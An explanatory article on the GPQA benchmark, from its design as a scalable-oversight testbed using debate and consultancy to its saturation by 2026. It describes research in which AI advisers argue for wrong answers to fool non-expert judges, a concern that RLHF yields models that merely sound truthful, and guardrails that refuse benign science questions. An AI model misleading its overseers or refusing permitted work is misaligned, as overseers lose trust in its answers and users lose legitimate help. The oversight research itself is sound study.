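# GPQA: from oversight testbed to saturated capability benchmark

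## Why GPQA was built and how people validated it

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four possible answers. David Rein, Julian Michael, Samuel Bowman and five colleagues at New York University released it in November 2023. Specialists with PhD-level training wrote the questions. "Google-proof" means that a capable person from another field usually gets a question wrong even with unrestricted use of the web.

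GPQA is best known as a benchmark for AI models. The *GPQA* entry in Inspect Evals, the UK government's suite of model tests, lists it under "Knowledge", and the top score on Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, is 96.3% on the 198 most strictly filtered questions. But a major motivation for building GPQA was the problem of trusting a model's work in a field where one has no expertise, Rein said in a podcast interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and it shaped how the NYU group made and checked the questions.

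### Judging a system that knows more

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) expect RLHF to produce models that merely sound truthful when raters can't tell the difference. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge the outputs of AI systems that know or can do more than they can. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) add that such supervision should stay reliable after models broadly pass human level.

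A method like that is hard to test because if nobody knows the right answer, nobody can mark the result. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this that she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less capable group supervises the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the result only at the end.

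In an invented example, much easier than a real GPQA question, a lawyer who knows no chemistry has to say what forms when propene reacts with hydrogen bromide in the presence of a peroxide. The options are 1-bromopropane, which is correct, and 2-bromopropane. The lawyer can question a language model that knows a fair amount of chemistry before choosing an answer, which a chemist then marks. If lawyers who follow some procedure come close to the chemists' accuracy, that gives some reason to think the procedure would also help on questions that no chemist can answer, although sandwiching can't avoid this extrapolation.

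Now suppose the model is instructed to argue for 2-bromopropane. It quotes Markovnikov's rule, under which the bromine attaches to the middle carbon, but doesn't mention that a peroxide reverses the rule for hydrogen bromide. The lawyer looks the rule up, finds it exactly as quoted, and picks the wrong answer.

This arrangement is consultancy: one adviser argues to the judge for a single answer, and a coin flip decides whether it is the right one. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF, with a lone adviser whom the judge has no reason to trust. (In a milder variant, open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it itself prefers.)

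Debate adds a second adviser, who argues for 1-bromopropane and so has a strong incentive to bring up the peroxide. The lawyer still knows no chemistry but now has a much narrower question to answer, whether peroxides reverse the rule, and can look that up in a textbook.

The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, a human picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with an analogy to complexity theory. Let H be a judge that can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks on a question q. If a single adviser supplies an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the judge can settle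 questions of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", a larger class. If the number of alternating moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. So if both sides play perfectly, a weak judge could in principle settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues treated the claim about lying as something to test by experiment.

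### The trouble with hidden stories

Such an experiment needs judges who don't know the answers, and early experiments had to ensure this by restricting the participants. Bowman and colleagues gave people exam questions from a collection called MMLU and barred them from searching the web. They also used reading-comprehension questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a five-minute limit. Participants scored 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the reading questions without help. When they could question a chat model, they scored 75% and 77%, about ten points above the model's own best results.

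Those averages exclude two people. In each group of five, one participant did far better unaided than the rest (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories) and also beat the model. The team left them out because it suspected that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. This is defensible, since a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who do worse than the model on their own. But if being good at trivia was enough to beat the model, the gap between the model and non-experts was small.

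The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built at NYU to test whether models understand long texts. Readers with unlimited time got 93.5% of its questions right. On about half of the questions, most people given only 45 seconds to search the text answered wrong. For their debate study, Michael and colleagues took questions from this hard half and cut the answer options to two. The debaters had read the story, but the judge could not see it. In each turn, the debaters could write up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be verified quotations. The judge could ask questions, but every extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

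Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates from NYU's debate team. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. This is modest evidence in favour of debate. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in 25 (p = 0.04), and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. The consultancies also started in June 2023, four months after the debates. When GPT-4 replaced the advisers, the difference disappeared, with judges choosing correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

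Human consultants assigned to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage from a dishonest consultant.

The size of the knowledge gap may matter a good deal. Earlier QuALITY experiments, with only one or two turns of argument, found no benefit from debate. Their judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned about as much from skimming as from the debaters. The old and new studies also differed in other ways, including debate length and whether judges could ask questions, so it is unclear how much the knowledge gap contributed to the different results.

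QuALITY couldn't give debaters a much larger advantage over judges. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) explained that in a long debate, the debaters keep quoting until the judge has the whole story and can ignore the arguments. The stories are also on the web, so judges had to work offline, a restriction hardly anyone would want when supervising a powerful AI system. The debaters' entire advantage was half an hour's reading, and it had to be recreated each time because someone who had judged one question about a story could not judge a second.

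In his slides, Bowman instead calls for settings where "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters." Hiding a document from judges isn't enough to create that need if they may have hours and the whole internet. They have to lack expertise that takes years to acquire.

### How a question was made

GPQA's question writers each had PhD-level training in a subfield of biology, chemistry or physics. They had to write questions that a colleague in the subfield could answer but an outsider could not. According to Bowman, the questions that worked best combined hard concepts with tradecraft, the working knowledge that specialists pick up but rarely write down.

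An expert validator from the question writer's field then tried to answer the question and commented on it, and the writer revised it once. A second expert validator tried to answer the revised version, but the writer did not revise it again, so any flaw that only the second expert noticed remained. Finally, three non-expert validators, who were skilled in other fields, tried to answer the question. They had unrestricted access to the web and could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

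Pay averaged almost $100 an hour. The rough budget for each question was two hours of skilled labour: 30 minutes for writing, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validations and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert validations. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on average, partly for the bonuses and partly out of interest. The whole dataset cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary. That is about $220 per question collected, compared with the $9.10 per question that Pang and colleagues report for QuALITY. Experts were also hard to recruit, since those with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already and little need for extra income.

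GPQA has three nested versions. The extended set contains all 546 questions, and the main set contains the 448 that remained after some filtering. Diamond, the version that nearly all published scores refer to, contains 198. A question is in Diamond only if both expert validators chose the answer that the writer had marked as correct, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

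### What the validators scored

The validation also tested how well people could answer the questions. On the extended set, expert validators chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

That sounds low for specialists in their own field, and it has two possible explanations. Some questions may be faulty. Or the questions are sound and the experts slipped, which is easy to do on hard material where even people in one subfield know different things. To separate the two, the team read through all the expert responses. In 25% of the cases where an expert had disagreed with the writer, the expert admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

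0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74

so experts stood behind the keyed answer on roughly 74% of the extended set. The correction runs in one direction only. It credits the experts for errors they acknowledged, and it deducts nothing for those who landed on the keyed answer by luck or faulty reasoning. An expert who was wrong and never realised it still counts against the question. The 74% is a sensible estimate of how many questions are sound, and the true share could lie on either side of it.

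The non-experts scored 34%, the figure that Artificial Analysis and others quote. That was nine points above chance, after more than half an hour of searching. If we crudely assume that people either know an answer or guess at random among the four options, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts, who scored 65%, knew about 53%.

The 65% expert score is for the extended set, but it is often applied to Diamond. Artificial Analysis reports it as the score of PhD experts on Diamond, and Inspect Evals cites it while running only the Diamond questions. The same validators can't provide a comparable figure for Diamond, because its questions were selected for their success. If their acknowledged mistakes are discounted, as above, they score 100% by construction. A model that gets 70% on Diamond has therefore not shown that it beats specialists.

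For oversight research, the gap between non-experts' 34% accuracy and experts' 65% justified the dataset's cost. The experts provide answers for grading a judge, at least where the question is sound. The low non-expert score rules out the possibility that a judge who does well simply looked the answers up. If physicists who get about a third of the chemistry questions right with Google start getting most of them right after listening to two debaters, the improvement comes from the debate. They can still use the web to check the debaters' sources, as a real supervisor would. The gap also survives repeated use far better than QuALITY's did, because a physicist who has judged one chemistry question still lacks a chemist's expertise.

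In 2023, the design still lacked a model that clearly outperformed the non-experts but fell short of the experts. GPT-4 with web search scored 39%, barely above the non-experts it was supposed to advise, and Bowman concluded that full trials with AI debaters would have to wait for better models.

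## Model scores from 2023 to 2026

Better models arrived within months, and the companies building them used GPQA to advertise them. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, its announcement, which AIwire (2024) reprinted, listed GPQA as the test of "graduate level expert reasoning" and MMLU as the test of undergraduate knowledge. The accompanying technical report, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, calls GPQA "of particular interest" because it was new and difficult.

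GPQA Diamond was hard enough to separate models that scored almost the same on MMLU. Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, scored 86.8% on MMLU and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but on Diamond Opus scored 50.4% and GPT-4 35.7%. Claude 3's training data ended in August 2023, three months before GPQA came out, so Opus is very unlikely to have memorised the questions, a safeguard that later models lack.

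GPQA is also cheap to run. A model answers each question with one letter, which a few lines of code can mark. One pass through the 198 questions with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs less than $20, going by the price and answer length in *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI.

The human scores also let companies compare their models with PhDs. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the September announcement of its o1 model, opens by saying that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 was the first model to beat them. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cites a score of 91.9% on Diamond as evidence of "PhD-level reasoning".

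Some early scores are easy to misread. OpenAI featured GPQA when it updated GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and HotHardware's *OpenAI ChatGPT GPT-4 Turbo Gets A Mid-Life Boost* reported a rise from about 35% to just under 50%. But OpenAI's public record of its test results, *simple-evals*, lists the previous GPT-4 Turbo at 41.4%, so the update itself added about eight points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Models* page of May 2024 gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 41.5%, but on the main set, so the score is a poor comparison with Anthropic's Diamond scores.

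GPT-4's 39% from 2023, scored with web search, is for the extended set and should be compared with the human results on that set. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) quotes it in a description of Diamond. GPT-4's score on Diamond, which Anthropic took from the GPQA paper, is the 35.7% above, for step-by-step reasoning without examples.

### From 50% to 95%

Scores from a single evaluator are easier to compare. Vals AI gave every model the same Diamond questions, once with five worked examples and once without. The spacing of its published scores suggests that most are averages of the two runs.

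| Model | Released | Score on Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% |

Scores rose 41 points in the first eighteen months, and then progress nearly stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro still held first place on 1 September 2026, although Vals AI had by then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models had little room left to improve, and even less if some of the questions they still missed are faulty.

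### How much came from reasoning

The biggest gain in the table, 23 points from GPT-4o to o1, coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI credited this training for o1's results, and its breakdown by subject fits that explanation. From GPT-4o to o1, accuracy on Diamond rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. A long chain of thought can often solve a physics problem by derivation, but it can't supply a missing fact about a protein.

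GPT-4o's score rose from 50.6% to 56.1% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question, still far below the 77.3% that o1 reached with a single answer to each.

o1 may differ from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning training. Vals AI made a cleaner comparison by testing several models with extended thinking on and off. The last column gives the average number of tokens (word fragments) per question.

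| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Tokens, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% | 1,760 and 13,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70.0% | 76.3% | 1,860 and 2,920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 1,960 and 10,490 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | 2,490 and 9,400 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% | 2,880 and 6,770 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% | 76.5% | 6,370 and 6,290 |

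Thinking added 4 to 8 points for the Claude and DeepSeek models and 23 for Grok 4 Fast. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5 points lower with thinking on, but this is a weak counterexample because it used about as many tokens with thinking off as with it on. The setting seems to have changed very little, and the drop may be partly luck.

In the Claude rows, the score rose 18 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking to Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking. Thinking accounts for 6 to 8 of those points, depending on which of the two models it is measured in. The remaining 10 to 12 came from other differences between the models, including that Opus is the larger line. Opus 4.5 without thinking also scored higher than 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

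OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. GPT-4.5, a large model from February 2025 that lacks o1's style of reasoning, scored 69.5%, while three versions of GPT-4o scored between 46% and 53%. Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score by only about five points, from 78.6% to 83.4%.

None of these pairs isolates the effect of reasoning training, because the switch controls only how long a model thinks when it answers. Reasoning training probably also improves the short working a model writes with thinking off, and the comparison then counts that gain as part of the base model's ability. The pairs also cannot rule out exposure to the questions. GPQA has been public since November 2023, and if a model was trained on the questions, that exposure is present in both modes.

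On balance, reasoning training best explains the jump in late 2024, but it was probably one of several causes of the climb from 75% to 95%.

### Why evaluators get different scores

Companies have an obvious motive to report flattering numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked eight developers by comparing the published Diamond score of one leading model from each with its own run. It divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5 this gives

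(85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 ≈ 0.55

when a result needs to reach about 1.96 to count as statistically significant. None of the eight did. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the test would not detect a company inflating its score by about four points, or in some cases six. Epoch AI had developer-reported scores for seven models. Six of these were higher than Epoch AI's own scores, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. This could reflect chance or a slight upward bias in the developers' scores, but either way it is very small compared with the 45-point rise.

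Test settings can matter much more. For the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI published a score of 46.0%, while Vals AI measured 53.8%. OpenAI warns that results are sensitive to prompting and notes a small change to the code that extracts the model's answer.

A low limit on answer length can greatly reduce a model's score. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a paper about a different benchmark, first ran Diamond with answers cut off at 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tops Vals AI's table, got 82 of 198 questions right because 103 of its replies contained no readable answer. The researchers repeated those 103 questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and 13 replies still had no readable answer.

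Refusals are a newer problem. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 guardrails against potentially harmful biology and chemistry requests, and these also block many GPQA questions. Vals AI recorded a score of 93.2% when it let Anthropic's fallback system pass refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score drops to 55.6% if refusals count as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered roughly 75 of the 198 questions, and these answers are included in Fable 5's higher score. Artificial Analysis (2026) used the same fallback in its tests.

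### Too close to rank

Even with identical settings, 198 questions are too few to separate the best models. Each question is worth half a point. If we treat the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a 95% score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 198) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 points, which gives a margin of roughly three points either way.

This slightly overstates the difficulty, since all models face the same questions and two models can be compared on only those where they disagree. Even so, a lead of five questions on a single pass is never statistically significant. The strongest case is when one model gets five questions right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. If the two were equally accurate, five such disagreements would all favor the same model one time in 16, which does not meet the usual one-in-20 threshold. In Vals AI's table,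 twelve models are within five questions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol, in second place, is half a question behind.

Researchers call a benchmark in this state saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a definition by Akhtar and colleagues, under which a benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and scores have reached an empirical ceiling.

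Diamond no longer reliably separates the very top models, although *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, from May 2026, still describes it as a meaningful discriminator for state-of-the-art systems. It does separate weaker and smaller models. At Vals AI, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 78% and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 83%.

### Retirement

GPQA took longer to saturate than many similar benchmarks. When OpenAI stopped updating its public results in July 2025, it had already marked two other tests in the table, MGSM and DROP, as saturated for its newer models, but not GPQA. Two months later, in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein called his own benchmark "mostly saturated or pretty close to it". By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described GPQA as "clearly saturated" after "remarkable staying power".

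Companies have since begun to drop GPQA. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, described the benchmark as saturated and said it planned to stop reporting scores on it. Vals AI has archived its GPQA leaderboard and no longer tests new models on the benchmark. In November 2026, the main results table on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page had no GPQA row, a year after the company led with the score for Gemini 3. OpenAI still publishes its scores. Its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 96.0%, close to the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis measured, but the score now appears in a table near the end.

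Epoch AI sees GPQA as typical of a benchmark design that no longer works: text-only questions, easy grading, at most a few hours of work per task, and experts who can beat the AI. It suggests giving up at least one of these four features. A test can use images. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears, the best model scored around 40%. A test can also use much longer tasks, such as a long series of card games, or rely on human judges by entering AI work for a conference's best-paper award. Or it can pose problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a computer can check.

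Rein had already taken a different approach at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He and his colleagues wanted a single scale covering models from GPT-2 in 2019 to current ones. A benchmark like GPQA covers a narrow range of difficulty. When models saturate it, researchers build a harder one, and Rein said in an interview published by The Transcript Desk that the two benchmarks are then very hard to compare.

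METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a person with relevant expertise. As Rein explained on AXRP, METR has people attempt tasks that range from picking out the file that holds a password to research engineering that takes a working day, and it averages the times of the successful attempts. Models then try the same tasks, and METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In September 2025, Rein said this length was about two hours for the best models and was doubling roughly every seven months.

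GPQA and task length measure different things. GPQA measures difficulty by how few people could answer a question, and Rein thinks this misses much of what people can do and models can't. Models were solving olympiad maths problems while still failing at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. Task length is designed to factor out rare expertise, and it comes closer to measuring how many steps a model can complete.

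Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and the best result on record by mid-2026, Epoch AI's model pages show Diamond scores rising from 49% to 97% and task length rising from 9 minutes to more than 17 hours, a factor of over 100. Task length is also hard to measure at the top of the scale, since the longest tasks that Rein described take people about 15 hours.

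## Audits of the questions and the meaning of a high score

A model that scores 96% on Diamond has chosen the answer marked correct on about 190 of 198 questions. Errors in the answer key make that score a less accurate measure of the model's scientific knowledge. After Twitter users criticised an error in one of the physics questions, Rein replied that he was confident many more questions contained mistakes, and he tried to work out how many.

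### How many questions are faulty

Rein started with the extended set, where the expert validators agreed with the question writers on about 74% of questions after he counted the validators' admitted mistakes as agreement. That leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt.

Diamond's filter relies on expert validators agreeing with the question's writer, but a validator can choose the keyed answer for a wrong reason, perhaps by sharing the writer's misconception. Rein therefore estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions were sound, where the upper figure assumes that validators always agreed for the right reasons. He guessed that agreement for wrong reasons was rare but had not measured it. The only way he could think of to measure it was to have writers and validators discuss each question together.

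A rough calculation shows how much hangs on that guess. Suppose 26% of the extended set is faulty, and a validator picks the keyed answer with probability q on a faulty question and p on a sound one. The validators' raw agreement rate of 65% requires 0.74p + 0.26q = 0.65. Among questions where both validators agree with the key, the faulty share is then

0.26q² / (0.26q² + 0.74p²)

If validators choose the answer in a faulty key only by chance (q = 0.25), about 3% of the surviving questions are faulty. If they choose it half the time, the figure is 15%. The filter therefore works well against random errors but much less well against mistakes that specialists tend to share. The true share would be higher still if nearly all specialists chose the faulty answer on some questions and none did on others.

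### A flawed question with a findable answer

The physics question that started the argument is about Kraus operators, matrices that describe how noise changes a quantum state. The question's wording attributes the operators to the state instead of the noise process, and one coefficient is wrong.

The first validator nevertheless accepted the keyed answer after admitting a careless mistake, and explained that a solver could have found it by elimination. Any valid set of Kraus operators has to meet a completeness condition, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one, so a solver can test each option against it. The second validator spotted the bad wording, but the writer had already used the single round of revision. A physicist who later contacted Rein had also found that the keyed answer could be worked out.

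This complicates the idea of an accuracy ceiling, the highest score that can reflect correct science. Rein assumed that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to give the answers marked correct on the faulty ones. If so, a rising score reflects improvement at science up to the ceiling, while further gains come from predicting the mistakes that question writers make. Rein thinks this skill is also useful, since many jobs involve understanding other people's errors, but it is not the skill companies advertise when they quote a GPQA score.

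### Later audits

Epoch AI looked at the Diamond questions that models still got wrong and concluded that at least 90% of the set is valid. This is an efficient way to find wrong answer keys, because good models should "fail" those questions. However, it can't find faulty questions for which models give the keyed answer.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for suspicious questions statistically. They collected answers from 114 models and, for each question, fitted a curve for the chance that a model of ability θ picks the keyed answer:

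P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models succeed at rate c and the strongest at rate d. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, more capable models match the answer key less often, which suggests the key is wrong. Across seven benchmarks, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged questions to be wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest.

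On Diamond the method flagged six of the 165 questions analysed, or 3.6%. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to check them, so they assumed that GPQA's key was right and counted all six as false alarms. They suggest that the stronger models chose wrong answers that GPQA's writers had designed to mislead non-experts. That is possible, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern. Two of the three most suspicious questions also require a judgement on which specialists could easily disagree, such as which kinds of error are most common.

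*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to nine benchmarks, but not to GPQA. Its results show that a few bad questions can greatly change a model's rank. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are invalid, and correcting them moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest.

A 2026 audit covered GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and MMMU-Pro, which uses images. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* reports that up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers, and that top models scored around 98% on the cleaned versions. Because 12% is an upper limit, the share on Diamond may be lower. The 98% is also weaker confirmation of the audit than it looks, because removing questions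 a model missed raises its score whether or not those questions were flawed. A model that scores 93% on Diamond misses 14 questions. If any ten of those were removed, it would have 184 right out of 188, or 98%.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), by an independent researcher, is the outlier. It estimates that at least 26% of Diamond questions are defective, which is at the pessimistic end of Rein's range. The audit relied heavily on AI models as judges, and its English and Chinese abstracts give different error rates (58% and 47%) for the other benchmark it covers. It deserves little weight until specialists have checked its findings.

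Top scores give another reason to doubt the high estimates of defective questions, or at least to doubt that the defects matter much. The top model in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* scores 96.3%, so it misses about seven questions. If 26% of Diamond were defective, the model would have picked the keyed answer on at least 44 of the 51 defective questions. Unless it had somehow learned the key, most of those questions would have to resemble the Kraus question, with a flaw that leaves the answer findable. Even if only 8% were defective, the model would have matched the key on at least nine of 16.

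On this evidence, perhaps 5 to 10% of Diamond questions are faulty. That is near the favourable end of Rein's range, where he guessed the figure would fall, but nobody has yet published a specialist review of all 198 questions.

### Do models beat PhDs?

The GPQA team's expert validators scored 81.3% on Diamond, but the filter guarantees them at least 50%, because at least one of the two validators got each question right. A score of 81.3% means both validators were right on about 63% of the questions and only one was right on the others.

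This effect can be strong. If every question were sound and every expert had a 65% chance of answering each one correctly, the two validators would score 100% on the questions they both got right, but a new expert would still score 65% on them. In practice, the filter also removes faulty and very obscure questions, so a new expert should do somewhat better on Diamond than on the extended set.

When OpenAI tested o1 in 2024, it had new experts answer the Diamond questions. It reported that they scored just under 70%, and its *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives an "expert baseline of 70%". This is the most reliable human score for Diamond because these experts played no part in choosing the questions.

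OpenAI announced its comparison of o1 with human experts without stating how many experts took part, how long they had, whether they could use the web, or whether each answered only questions in their own field. All of these could move the experts' score by several points. If one expert answered each question, the experts' 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way from chance alone, and o1's 77.3% was only seven points higher.

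o1's lead also came from physics. In chemistry and biology it scored slightly below the experts' overall average. OpenAI published no expert scores by subject, so it is unclear whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry.

Models now score about 26 points higher than PhDs on Diamond, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The claim that models beat PhDs on it is therefore very likely true, if it means PhDs whom a company can hire to answer short questions. A leading specialist with an afternoon and a library might do much better, but nobody has published that comparison.

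### Is it recall?

Many GPQA questions seem to require both specialist facts and the ability to put them together, in proportions that vary by subject. Capable people from other fields fail the test, presumably because they lack specialist knowledge, which supports the objection that GPQA tests knowledge more than reasoning. The objection is partly right, particularly for biology. But if the answers were mostly facts that one could look up, non-experts with web access would have scored well above 34%.

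Models may also have seen the questions during training, which would be more damaging. Epoch AI warns of this risk for benchmark questions and puts its logs behind a CAPTCHA so that automated crawlers don't collect them. The GPQA questions have been public for three years, so some exposure is likely.

Studies of other tests suggest that prior exposure to the questions can affect scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU questions in their original wording, in paraphrase, and with indirect references in place of that wording. Most models did worse as the wording moved further from the original. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 20 points. Harder wording may explain some of the drop, but a model that knew the material should not lose so much.

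Reasoning makes it harder to detect that questions have leaked into a model's training. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compared accuracy on leaked and clean questions while cutting away more and more of the chain of thought. The gap widened drastically as the reasoning was removed. With its full reasoning, a model can solve many of the clean questions too, which hides the advantage it gets from memory on the leaked ones. Vals AI's scores with thinking turned off can't replace this test, because most of those models still wrote about 2,000 tokens or more per question.

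Neither study shows how much memorisation raised scores on GPQA. The best evidence against memorisation comes from the subject scores. o1 gained 33 points over GPT-4o in physics and about 25 in chemistry, but only 8 in biology, where it still missed almost a third of the questions. All three subjects are in the same public file, so a model that had memorised the file would have done about as well in biology as in physics. This is good evidence that o1 hadn't memorised the whole file, but it doesn't rule out partial memorisation in later models.

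New questions are a better check on whether a model relies on memory or multiple-choice tricks. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced FrontierScience, whose Olympiad part has 100 original science problems written by international olympiad medallists. GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, scored 77% on these, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. The problems ask for a number, an expression or a short phrase, so there are no options to eliminate. A model that owed its GPQA score mainly to memory or such tricks would have done far worse.

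The 15-point drop does not measure memorisation either, because the problems are different and may be harder. Building the set also included discarding some tasks that OpenAI's own models had solved.

### What 96% establishes

Lucky guessing explains little of a score this high. Even if a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it must know about 95% of the keyed answers to score 96%. A model with this score can nearly always find the answer that a specialist marked as correct on a short, closed question in biology, chemistry or physics. Since most of those answers are sound, it must know a great deal of graduate-level science and be able to apply it.

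The last few points are harder to interpret. The difference between 92% and 96% on Diamond is eight questions, and the audits suggest that at least that many of its questions are faulty. A model that gains those eight may have learned more science, become better at guessing what a question writer had in mind, or seen the answer key, and readers can't tell which from the score.

A high GPQA score also doesn't show how well a model does on longer, less tidy work. The second part of FrontierScience has 60 research subtasks written by PhD-level scientists. GPT-5 marked each answer against a ten-point rubric, with seven points needed to pass. GPT-5.2 passed 25% of the subtasks in the same month that OpenAI quoted its 92% on GPQA. That result is a year old, and newer models may do much better.

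## Oversight experiments on GPQA and on other tasks

Models are now far better than they were in 2023, when Bowman put off full AI debates on GPQA, but nobody seems to have published such debates with human judges. Researchers have instead used language models as judges or moved to other tasks.

### The NYU coding pilots

In 2024, the NYU group tried to test debate across a large gap in expertise, using computer code instead of GPQA. Five people who could not program acted as judges. Each question gave them a function, an input and two possible outputs, and they had to pick the correct output. Language models served as the debaters and consultants. The judges could use a search engine but opened less than one web page per session on average.

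The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions. The first used easy questions, and GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for the wrong outputs. The second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. The researchers removed the hints and gave the model defending the wrong output a doctored record of the program's run. It still made obvious mistakes, and so did the model defending the right output.

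As a result, judges did well even with a lone consultant. The researchers took this as a sign that the experiment was not working, because an adviser with a real advantage should often be able to fool a judge who can't program. They dropped the project and did not count it as evidence against debate. This seems right, since testing whether debate exposes persuasive lies requires advisers who can tell them.

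Michael and colleagues had encountered a similar problem when they used GPT-4 as a consultant on the QuALITY stories. They suggested that training models to be helpful and honest may have made them poor at defending wrong answers.

### GPQA with model judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates and consultancies on nine tasks, including GPQA. They used 128 questions per task, each with two answer options. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds, in turns of up to 150 words. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

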